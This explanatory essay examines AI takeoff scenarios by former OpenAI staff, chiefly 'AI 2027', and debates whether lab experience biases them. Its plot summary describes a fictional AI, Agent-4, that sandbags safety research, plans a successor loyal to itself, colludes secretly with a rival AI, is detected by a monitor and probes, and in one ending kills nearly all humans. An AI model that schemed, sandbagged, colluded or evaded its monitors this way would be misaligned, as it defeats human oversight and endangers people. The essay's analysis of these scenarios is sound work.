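# Former AI Lab Employees as Authors of AI Takeoff Scenarios

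## The scenarios, their authors and the ideas behind them

Some of the most widely read accounts of how AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it come from former OpenAI employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, once a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on AI governance, led the team behind *AI 2027* (April 2025), a story of the coming years with dated events. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

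Readers disagree about how much an author's past work at an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) improves a scenario. Admirers hold that working in a lab teaches a person how research gets done and how decisions get made there, which outsiders can only guess at. Critics reply that former insiders keep the company's view of the world, in which the lab is central and rivals, governments, courts and physical limits barely matter. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed its forecast, and both sides can cite this in their favour.

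### How a takeoff is supposed to work

A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and the usual reason for expecting one is research automation, the use of AI to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Suppose a lab trains a model that writes code well. Its staff use the model to set up and run more experiments each week, and some of those experiments lead to a better way to train models. The next model is a better research assistant, so the next round of research goes faster.

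A takeoff that runs on this loop, with each round faster than the last, is an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Irving J. Good described the idea in 1965. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) retells his version, in which a machine able to design better machines would start a chain reaction and be the last invention people ever needed to make.

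In the first half of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a lab makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. They credit algorithms with about half of current AI progress and growing compute with the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter if compute keeps growing at its old rate. The multiplier also includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so a lab whose engineers write code three times faster does not automatically have a multiplier of three.

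In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, rises to 2, and reaches 3 in January 2027. Algorithmic research that would take unaided people eighteen months takes twelve months at a multiplier of 1.5, nine at 2, and six at 3.

That arithmetic does not guarantee an explosion. Later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones, and the loop speeds up only while the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty does. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that progress has a ceiling. They imagine that the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human research, and that AI then makes the research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. The AI would reach in 18 to 37 days the limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years. A fast takeoff therefore requires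 a lot of room for improvement when the AI starts its research, but not endless improvement.

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that better algorithms have contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling. Ten years at that rate would give five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs working on AI research could make that much progress in a year or less. In the terms of *AI 2027*, that is a multiplier of at least ten, averaged over the year.

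Most of this could happen out of public view through internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use it. In *AI 2027*, the leading American lab, the fictional OpenBrain, holds back a model called Agent-2 and uses it for research. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. If the real world is at all like this, the strongest evidence about a takeoff will be inside the labs, which is the best reason to care whether an author has worked in one. But such knowledge goes out of date, and Kokotajlo had been out of OpenAI for a year when *AI 2027* appeared.

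### Four works with different aims

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* came first, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and had not yet joined OpenAI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year. Kokotajlo complained that most stories are "written backwards" from an ending the author has already chosen, and that most serious talk about the future of AI was too abstract to learn from. He expected events to diverge from his account before long. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should first produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that had done better.

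Kokotajlo meant to continue his scenario past 2026 but did not. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, explains that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it and that he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. In the note that Manuel copied, Kokotajlo himself says he "chickened out", and both explanations may be true.

*Situational Awareness* followed in June 2024. It has five chapters and runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. It is an argument about trends, whereas Kokotajlo's works are stories. Aschenbrenner first claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He then turns to superintelligence, the theft of lab secrets by China and an eventual American government project. He wanted to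 influence people in power. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, compares his aim to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet threat. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told her that when he read it, he thought it was the document some general would pick up and act on.

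*AI 2027*, published online on 3 April 2025 under five names, has a different stated purpose from the previous work. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, and they denied that they were recommending anything. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which it slows. They wrote the story period by period until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of companies and governments. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later.

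The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Its six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. When they announced the plan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. They do forecast the effects that would follow if governments adopted it. Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor that he had aimed for careful analysis more than persuasion, and expected to annoy a lot of people with "clumsy framing".

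### The authors and their departures from OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress, the NZ Herald reported. He resigned in April 2024, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024); Alexander's date of "mid-2024" fits the public quarrel that followed. TIME reported that he risked his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, though he remained under confidentiality agreements. He had come to think that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He worked on forecasting and policy there and did not train models. He told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes when the board fired and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

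Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19, worked at the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed, and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked there on the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he was fired for alleged leaking, citing one person with knowledge of the matter.

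He gave a different account in an interview that Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", shared it with board members after a security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. The supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a date he said OpenAI had already effectively made public. He also said the company told him outright that the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. Goldman records an OpenAI spokesperson's denial that the security concerns he had raised led to his firing; the spokesperson said they "did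 not lead to his separation". Both accounts come from interested parties. Neither disputes that he shared the document, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired.

Two months later he published his essay and launched an investment fund based on the same thesis, and the fund narrowly survived a collapse in July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*).

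Each of the two best-known works has one author who used to work at an AI lab. *AI 2027* has five authors, and only Kokotajlo had worked at a lab. Eli Lifland co-founded AI Digest, did research on the robustness of AI systems and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard and had held a policy fellowship. Scott Alexander is a blogger who volunteered to rewrite the text to make it more enjoyable to read.

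Of the five, only Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but some accounts get this wrong. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write that all five "had left OpenAI", some of them convinced that the company did not put humanity's fate first. This error exaggerates both sides of the dispute, because a scenario by five former employees would look like the shared testimony of insiders or the shared blind spot of one workplace. Any influence OpenAI did have on the text must have come through Kokotajlo, through the outside experts who commented, or through general talk in a field where lab employees and independent researchers know each other well.

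### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about these works often switch between claiming that insiders know more, that insiders are biased, and that the scenarios are wrong, though any one of these can be true without the others.

The claim that insiders know more needs better evidence than a job title, such as something specific they knew before outsiders did or a better record on the same forecasting questions. Aschenbrenner did not claim to have secret information. He wrote that his essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field "or SF-gossip", SF being San Francisco. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Few people outside the labs knew how seriously researchers took these ideas, so the essay did convey some inside knowledge.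 But this was knowledge of what researchers believed, and its value as a guide to the future depends on how good their grounds were.

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it is no surprise when the companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. His critics apply this argument about bias to Kokotajlo himself, saying that a person who resigns over safety may still share his employer's assumptions about how AI advances and whose decisions count.

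That suspicion seems fair, but it is not yet evidence. It would help to compare an author's views before and after working at a lab, or to compare former lab employees with people who never worked at one. *What 2026 looks like* records Kokotajlo's views before he took the job. His four co-authors are a weaker control group than they first appear, because they spent months working with him. Alexander describes his own part as "trying to absorb their worldview".

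An author's career can't show whether a scenario is wrong, because a biased writer can still be right and a well-informed one can misjudge what a president or a judge will do. Events and measurements have to settle that, and they can test only the claims each author committed to. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. If no intelligence explosion happens in 2027, that would therefore count against the authors, but by less than the title suggests. *Plan A* is even harder to test. It would not be refuted if Washington and Beijing never signed a deal, but it does commit to the view that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years.

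## What the scenarios show and what they leave out

Critics charge that these scenarios neglect everyone outside the lab. Readers can test this by noting who makes each decision in a plot. A scenario is lab-centred if its outcome depends mainly on decisions made inside one lab. *AI 2027* suits this check best because it dates every event and usually says who was present.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

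Kokotajlo and colleagues begin their scenario in mid-2025, when AI agents impress people in demonstrations but bungle real work. By the end of that year OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Its leaders think they are racing both other American companies and China, whose leading company is the fictional DeepCent. They decide to build Agent-1, an AI that is especially good at AI research. They first use it in-house, then release it in early 2026, once competitors have caught up with OpenBrain's previous public model.

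In mid-2026 China's General Secretary, who distrusts software companies, gives in to the hawks in his party and starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal an OpenBrain model's weights (the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model), but perhaps only once, so China's leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1.

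Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs. The safety team finds that an escaped copy might be able to hack into servers and survive there. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to concentrate on research. In February the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Someone in the government suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but tech executives who advise the President talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security requirements. These come too late to stop Chinese agents from using an insider's credentials to copy the weights, in 25 fragments, in under two hours.

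By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped produce Agent-3, which writes code better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Experiments still need compute, and each extra coder adds less than the one before. By June the algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July rival American labs see that they are losing and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain.

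In September, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning it has not adopted the goals its makers intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 ended up caring about success and treating its written rules as a nuisance. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

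Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Both signs are indirect, and neither is proof. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

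In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea when his employees protest. The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

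In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon advises most senior officials in Washington. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart reach a secret understanding, drive both countries into an arms build-up, and then propose a peace under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI serves its two predecessors rather than either country, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

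In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts the private channel through which copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To restore that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under the committee's control. The superintelligence makes a deal with DeepCent's misaligned AI, which betrays China, and people survive.

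### Who makes the decisions

| Turning point | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: build AI for AI research | OpenBrain's leaders | Rival labs try to keep up |
| Mid-2026: nationalise Chinese AI research | China's General Secretary | Party hawks press him |
| January 2027: keep Agent-2 in-house | OpenBrain's leaders | A few dozen officials know |
| February 2027: steal Agent-2 | China's leaders | Spies inside OpenBrain |
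| February 2027: leave OpenBrain private | The President | Tech executives advise him |
| July 2027: refuse to slow OpenBrain | The President | Rival labs want regulation |
| September 2027: keep using Agent-4 | OpenBrain's leaders | Safety staff want it frozen |
| October 2027: leak the memo | One whistleblower | The press, then Congress |
| October 2027: race or slow down | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Safety staff and public pressure |
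| Race ending: turn down China's offer of a pause | The President | OpenBrain's leaders urge him on; most Americans favour talks |
| Slowdown ending: close rival projects | The President | Rival chief executives agree to it |
| Both endings: the US–China settlement | Mostly the two countries' AIs | Human leaders accept the terms |

OpenBrain's leaders decide three of these twelve turning points on their own, and the President decides four. Dividing the plot differently would change these totals, but the White House would still matter about as much as the company, so *AI 2027* is not strictly lab-centred. The critics are still partly right, because three of the President's four decisions leave OpenBrain on the course its leaders had already chosen, and in at least two of them he follows advice from the industry. When he does reshape the industry, he does so in a way that gives OpenBrain the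 compute.

Very few people decide the outcome. The two endings differ by two votes on a committee of ten, with one leading to extinction and the other to a future with flying cars. Public anger is the same in both branches up to the vote, but it helps persuade the committee in only one of them.

China decides two of the turning points and influences most of the others, because OpenBrain's leaders answer nearly every call for caution by pointing out that DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is close behind. DeepCent has a much smaller part than OpenBrain. Readers learn what OpenBrain's safety team, executives and staff each want, while DeepCent mostly carries out the Communist Party's orders.

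Congress and the courts do little in *AI 2027*. When OpenBrain seeks the White House's support in February 2027, a note explains that Congress and the judiciary are "too slow, too divided and/or deferential" to the President, and too poorly informed, to stop the company. Congress later issues subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, votes payments for people who have lost their jobs, but no judge rules on anything. *AI 2027* acknowledges that seizing rivals' data centres against the will of their chief executives would be a "political and legal nightmare", and avoids this by having the executives accept token payments and places in the merged organisation instead of suing. The courts' only real influence comes in 2028, when the Oversight Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI for the election, partly because it fears how Congress, the public and the courts would react if it didn't.

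Investors supply money and push up OpenBrain's value, but they never force a decision. OpenBrain's board of directors appears only once, in the remark that people at the company can follow their AIs about as well as the board can follow the company. The board's near absence is surprising, because the lead author worked at OpenAI when its board fired the chief executive. The board lost that fight, and its small role here may reflect what he concluded from it.

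### Details that look like inside knowledge

Most of the details that make much of *AI 2027* read like a company's internal files were public by April 2025 or were the authors' estimates.

In the story, for example, OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power in June 2027 on running copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to their own compute forecast, published with the story, for the number of copies and their speed. They do not say that any real lab divides its compute this way, and a reader can't tell whether experience at OpenAI influenced the split.

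The low standing of the safety staff looks more like something the lead author, Kokotajlo, had lived through. About 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, which means giving AI the goals its makers intend. In May 2027 new security rules push out people who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. But newspapers had covered the disputes over safety at OpenAI since 2024, with Kokotajlo as a source. OpenBrain's plan for aligning its models also follows one announced in 2023 by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team. A less public detail is the estimate that each leading lab has between zero and a few dozen researchers working on how to align superhuman AI. AI 2027 gives no source for this estimate. A former employee might well know the number,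 though an outsider could guess at it from the names on published papers.

OpenBrain starts at the second of five security levels that RAND researchers defined in a public 2024 report. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the web edition, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security, and they mostly cannot yet impose rules that would slow down research. To support the claim that Chinese spies have been inside the company for years, the authors link to a BBC article and to Aschenbrenner's chapter on lab security. One former OpenAI employee's essay therefore serves as evidence in another's scenario, so treating the two works as independent testimony about lab security would count some of the same evidence twice.

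The idea that labs keep their best models to themselves for a while also sounds like inside knowledge. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a few months often pass between internal results and a release, but the real case they give is an inference. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, eight months after Kokotajlo left, and they write that the company had "likely" been working on it for many months and "presumably" had an earlier version. They are just as careful about whether labs let models reason in streams of numbers that people can't read. They say that, to their knowledge, no leading lab had done so in its main models, and the technique they describe comes from a paper that Meta researchers published in 2024.

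Even the story's gossip comes from public sources. The phrase "feeling the AGI", which sounds like office slang, links to a press report about OpenAI's chief scientist. The story also mentions private talk, going back at least a decade, of someone using AI to seize power. Its evidence is an old email to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The authors do openly rely on private information at one point, near the end. They say, based on personal conversations with people at the leading labs, that most of these people don't expect to need any slowdown. As with Aschenbrenner's essay, this is knowledge of what people in the labs believe, and an outsider could have learned it by talking to the same people.

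Experience at OpenAI may have helped more with choosing among public facts than with supplying secret ones. The RAND report was available to anyone, but it takes some feel for office politics to write the scene in which the chief executive pretends to be neutral and then proposes a compromise that lets work continue at almost full speed.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*, and what their method could correct

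Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time and started over many times, which exposes contradictions. If China steals a model in February, for example, they have to decide when writing March how many chips China has to run it on and how much that speeds up its research. But rewriting does little to correct an assumption they bring to every draft, such as a single leading company or a passive Congress.

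The authors wrote the race ending without aiming at any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show people staying in control from roughly the same starting point, and found it harder to write. They say it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. The slowdown ending is partly the kind of story Kokotajlo had once complained about, written backwards from a chosen ending, so the race ending is the better guide to what the authors expected.

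The tabletop exercises brought in other people's judgement. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen" exercises in one place and over 30 in another, perhaps because the team kept running them. Each lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. Most games end in superintelligence. In some, governments do nothing and leave power to the leading company. In others, someone invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate into a world war.

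This range suggests that the published plot is one of many the authors could have defended. But every exercise begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Players can change how governments respond, but they can't test whether governments, courts or competitors would have prevented the situation. The AI Futures Project says it starts there because April 2027 is the last point at which its forecast feels close to robust, and because major government intervention before then is unlikely. That judgement is defensible, but it is the one critics dispute, and the exercises take it for granted.

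Outside comments could in principle correct anything in a scenario, including the politics. The published list of reviewers includes several former OpenAI employees, such as Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo, and Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, and the economist Anton Korinek are also on it. But the list leans heavily towards people who already work on AI safety, policy or forecasting, and a draft can go through a hundred such readers and keep an assumption that most of them share. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue, but not of what governments would do.

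The team also offered money for corrections after publication: $100 for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The AI Futures Project's blog later revised one of the central assumptions, OpenBrain's dominance. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, so it gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind.

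### The turn to government in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner begins his essay with the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco." He estimates that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them there and in the AI labs, understand what is coming.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on trends that outsiders can check. He combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms into a single measure, effective compute. If a lab uses ten times as much computing power, and its new methods need only a tenth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown a hundredfold. He estimates that the two factors have contributed about equally, together raising effective compute roughly tenfold a year. In his view, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expects a similar jump by the end of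 2027, from roughly another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute and from better ways of putting models to work. The trends don't show whether a model with 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 could do an AI researcher's job, so readers have to decide how far to trust his judgement on that.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, possibly through something like defence contracts, because he can't believe it would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He wants labs to guard their research secrets and model weights far more closely, since he thinks leaks to China would destroy the lead America needs to proceed carefully.

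The President in *AI 2027* considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027 and decides against it. Two former OpenAI employees who left the company in the same month therefore made different predictions about nationalisation, one of the most important political decisions in their scenarios. In both scenarios, a small number of executives or security officials make the important choices, and legislatures and courts have little power to stop them.

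### *Plan A* and the purpose of a scenario

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments are in charge from the start. The AI Futures Project again cites "direct experience at OpenAI" among its sources. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* also signed *Plan A*. The fifth, Alexander, wrote some of the text but did not sign it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario's plot. In the late 2020s an American president concludes that the United States can't slow down alone without handing China an advantage, and proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither country trusts the other, so they trace the world's AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become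 and raise it together.

Existing companies keep training models below the ceiling, and because AI research is now public, dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s the governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years while those AIs work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040. The governments can't wait indefinitely, because the treaty might collapse, and because either country could be training a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that nobody found.

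No single lab determines the outcome in this scenario, but its authors still pay close attention to what happens inside labs. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, covers who may see algorithmic secrets, who gets real-time access to data centres, and how quickly others learn about experiments and training runs. These rules would apply to every company, and people who know how research works are well placed to write them.

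*Plan A* also has weak points, mainly in its politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the openness about research but objects that the agreement contains no decision procedures. In *total research transparency would be nice*, by contrast, openness is the main mechanism for deciding on regulation. The objection seems stronger the more the two governments want different things. Seeing each other's research would help them argue from the same facts, but it wouldn't settle who gives way when they disagree about raising the ceiling.

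A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the government would probably take over the AI companies if voters and politicians came to fear AI as much as the plot of *Plan A* requires, and that *Plan A* has no scenario in which this happens. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes closer to such a takeover.

The change of purpose explains more of the difference between the two works than the change of authors, since mostly the same people wrote both. *AI 2027* tries to predict what governments would do. *Plan A* chooses what the American government does and then tries to predict the consequences. Alexander says that America "makes only good choices", while every other country acts in its own interest. The fifteen months between the two works may also have made a difference, since the authors had more evidence and had heard many criticisms by then.

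*Plan A* therefore answers only part of the criticism of former insiders. It shows that people with a background at OpenAI can imagine governments taking control and work out in detail how they might do it, but not that the authors now think this likely. They expect that, without a deal, AI companies will keep racing until people lose control of their AIs or a tiny group ends up with enormous power. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not stepped in. This forecast of what happens without a deal is still close to *AI 2027*. Critics can still argue that the authors underestimate how likely governments, courts and competitors are to interfere without a plan to follow.

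## Whether working at OpenAI produced the focus on one company

Some critics blame the small role of rivals, courts and Congress in *AI 2027* on Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. The blogger SE Gyges made this argument most fully in "AGI: Probably Not 2027", published in August 2025, and defended it in a follow-up after readers objected.

### Gyges's case and Neel Nanda's reply

Gyges starts with OpenAI's finances. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges calculated that it would run out of money by 2030 at the latest unless it changed course or kept finding investors. He doubted that chatbot subscriptions could close the gap, because at least two strong competitors sell a similar service at a similar price. OpenAI's spending therefore makes sense only if future research earns far more than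 any current product. *AI 2027* describes such a future, in which OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges wrote that if he had to pitch OpenAI to investors who would believe anything, he would read them the scenario.

He then looks for questions in the forecast that he thinks should be answered "maybe": whether the standard tests of AI ability measure what matters in real research, whether the trends in those tests will continue, and whether a model that got top marks would speed up research much. *AI 2027* assumes the answer to each is yes, which is also the answer that would benefit OpenAI most.

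Gyges sees the same slant in the plot. OpenBrain leads by a few months, a gap that outsiders can hardly check, and in one ending the President helps it by shutting down its American rivals. OpenBrain also behaves like a company that has to sell things, releasing a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public although outside testers have found that the model, if retrained, could help amateurs make biological weapons. Gyges argues that Google has enough cash to keep such a model for its own use, and that a story based on Google DeepMind would at least have included that possibility.

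Gyges doesn't accuse Kokotajlo of bad faith. He doesn't think OpenAI paid anyone to write the scenario, and he calls any shares Kokotajlo still owns "incredibly weak evidence" of bias. He puts most of the blame on the information people get at work. A company gives time to projects that look promising for it and repeats the facts in its favour, but it seldom looks for reasons why its technology might be worth little. Kokotajlo spent thousands of hours in that setting, thinking about how OpenAI could win a race. Gyges believes this would skew the perspective of anyone, even someone who rejected most of what the company said about itself. He also doesn't think resigning in protest undoes the effect, since people usually resign over one particular complaint and keep their other assumptions.

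Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, called this argument "completely ridiculous and ignorant of the background context of the authors". He knew from reading and talking to Kokotajlo that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI. Nanda also pointed out that most of the main authors had never worked at any lab, and that Kokotajlo had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to keep his integrity. He was frustrated that people so often blamed disagreement on bias when the other person might have actual reasons.

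In response, Gyges narrowed his claim. He agreed that Kokotajlo had known the general idea of self-improving AI long before 2022, but he traced the specific path, with its particular technology, business model and competitors, to OpenAI. He doubted that Kokotajlo had anything so specific in mind before taking the job. He also conceded that he would probably have made "basically the same criticism" of the text if Kokotajlo had never worked there. His reason was that OpenAI more or less sets the agenda for the whole industry, and its version of events may have more believers outside the company than inside.

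### What the concession does to the argument

If Gyges would have made the same criticism of an outsider's text, his criticism depends on the text, and Kokotajlo's career adds nothing to it. That career might still explain how mistakes got into the scenario, but someone would first have to show that they are mistakes.

Gyges also ends up with two explanations that predict different things. If working at OpenAI makes people focus on one company, former employees should write scenarios centered on one company more often than other people, whereas the two groups should differ little if OpenAI influences everyone in the field.

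His main evidence is that so many open questions get the answer OpenAI would like, which he thinks is unlikely to be chance. But the questions are not independent, so their agreement is less surprising than ten coin flips all landing heads, which happens about once in a thousand tries. Anyone who expects AI to automate AI research soon will probably also believe that the tests are meaningful, that the trends will continue and that a small lead matters a lot, so one belief can produce most of the answers. OpenAI's leaders and Kokotajlo might share that belief because they influenced each other, because they had read the same earlier writers, or because the evidence supports it.

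The scenario also contains plenty that OpenAI would not want investors to read, including the theft of OpenBrain's model and the ending in which almost everyone dies. Gyges's answer is that nobody can describe a technology as dangerous without also making it sound valuable. He has a point, since weapons are hard to sell if nobody fears them. But if triumph and extinction both count as advertising, no story about powerful AI could be evidence against his theory.

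The fictional company resembles a lab that needs customers, but so does Anthropic, which also depends on sales and investment. And OpenAI was the best-known AI company in early 2025, so a writer who had never worked there might well have used it as the model for the fictional leading company.

*AI 2040: Plan A* offers a better test, because in 2025 Gyges named some policies that OpenAI would have strong reasons to oppose, including nationalising the companies, developing AI through an international consortium, and setting much stricter conditions for releasing a model. He thought it likely that Kokotajlo was "completely unable to see outside their narrative". A year later, Kokotajlo and most of his co-authors recommended public research and a ceiling on AI's abilities, which would destroy the lead OpenAI's investors are paying for. Kokotajlo could clearly see beyond OpenAI's business plan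 by then, although he had left the company over two years earlier and any influence may have faded.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

The idea that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world is older than OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, neither of whom worked at an AI lab, debated it at length on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI able to improve its own design might advance rapidly inside one small project before anyone else could react. Hanson, of George Mason University, replied that a single team was unlikely to get so far ahead because progress comes from many small innovations that spread through the economy.

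This idea seems to have influenced OpenAI rather than come from it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and Gyges himself calls the company an offshoot of the movement that worried about such things. Kokotajlo could have picked up the idea from the same movement, as could his co-author Thomas Larsen, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute.

People outside the labs have continued to write such stories. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, describe a fictional company, Galvanic, whose AI escapes and wipes out humanity. Josh Clymer, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, posted "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. In his story, an AI subverts the lab that built it and then takes over the world. The lab's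 name, OpenEye, suggests that outsiders also had OpenAI in mind when they invented a leading lab.

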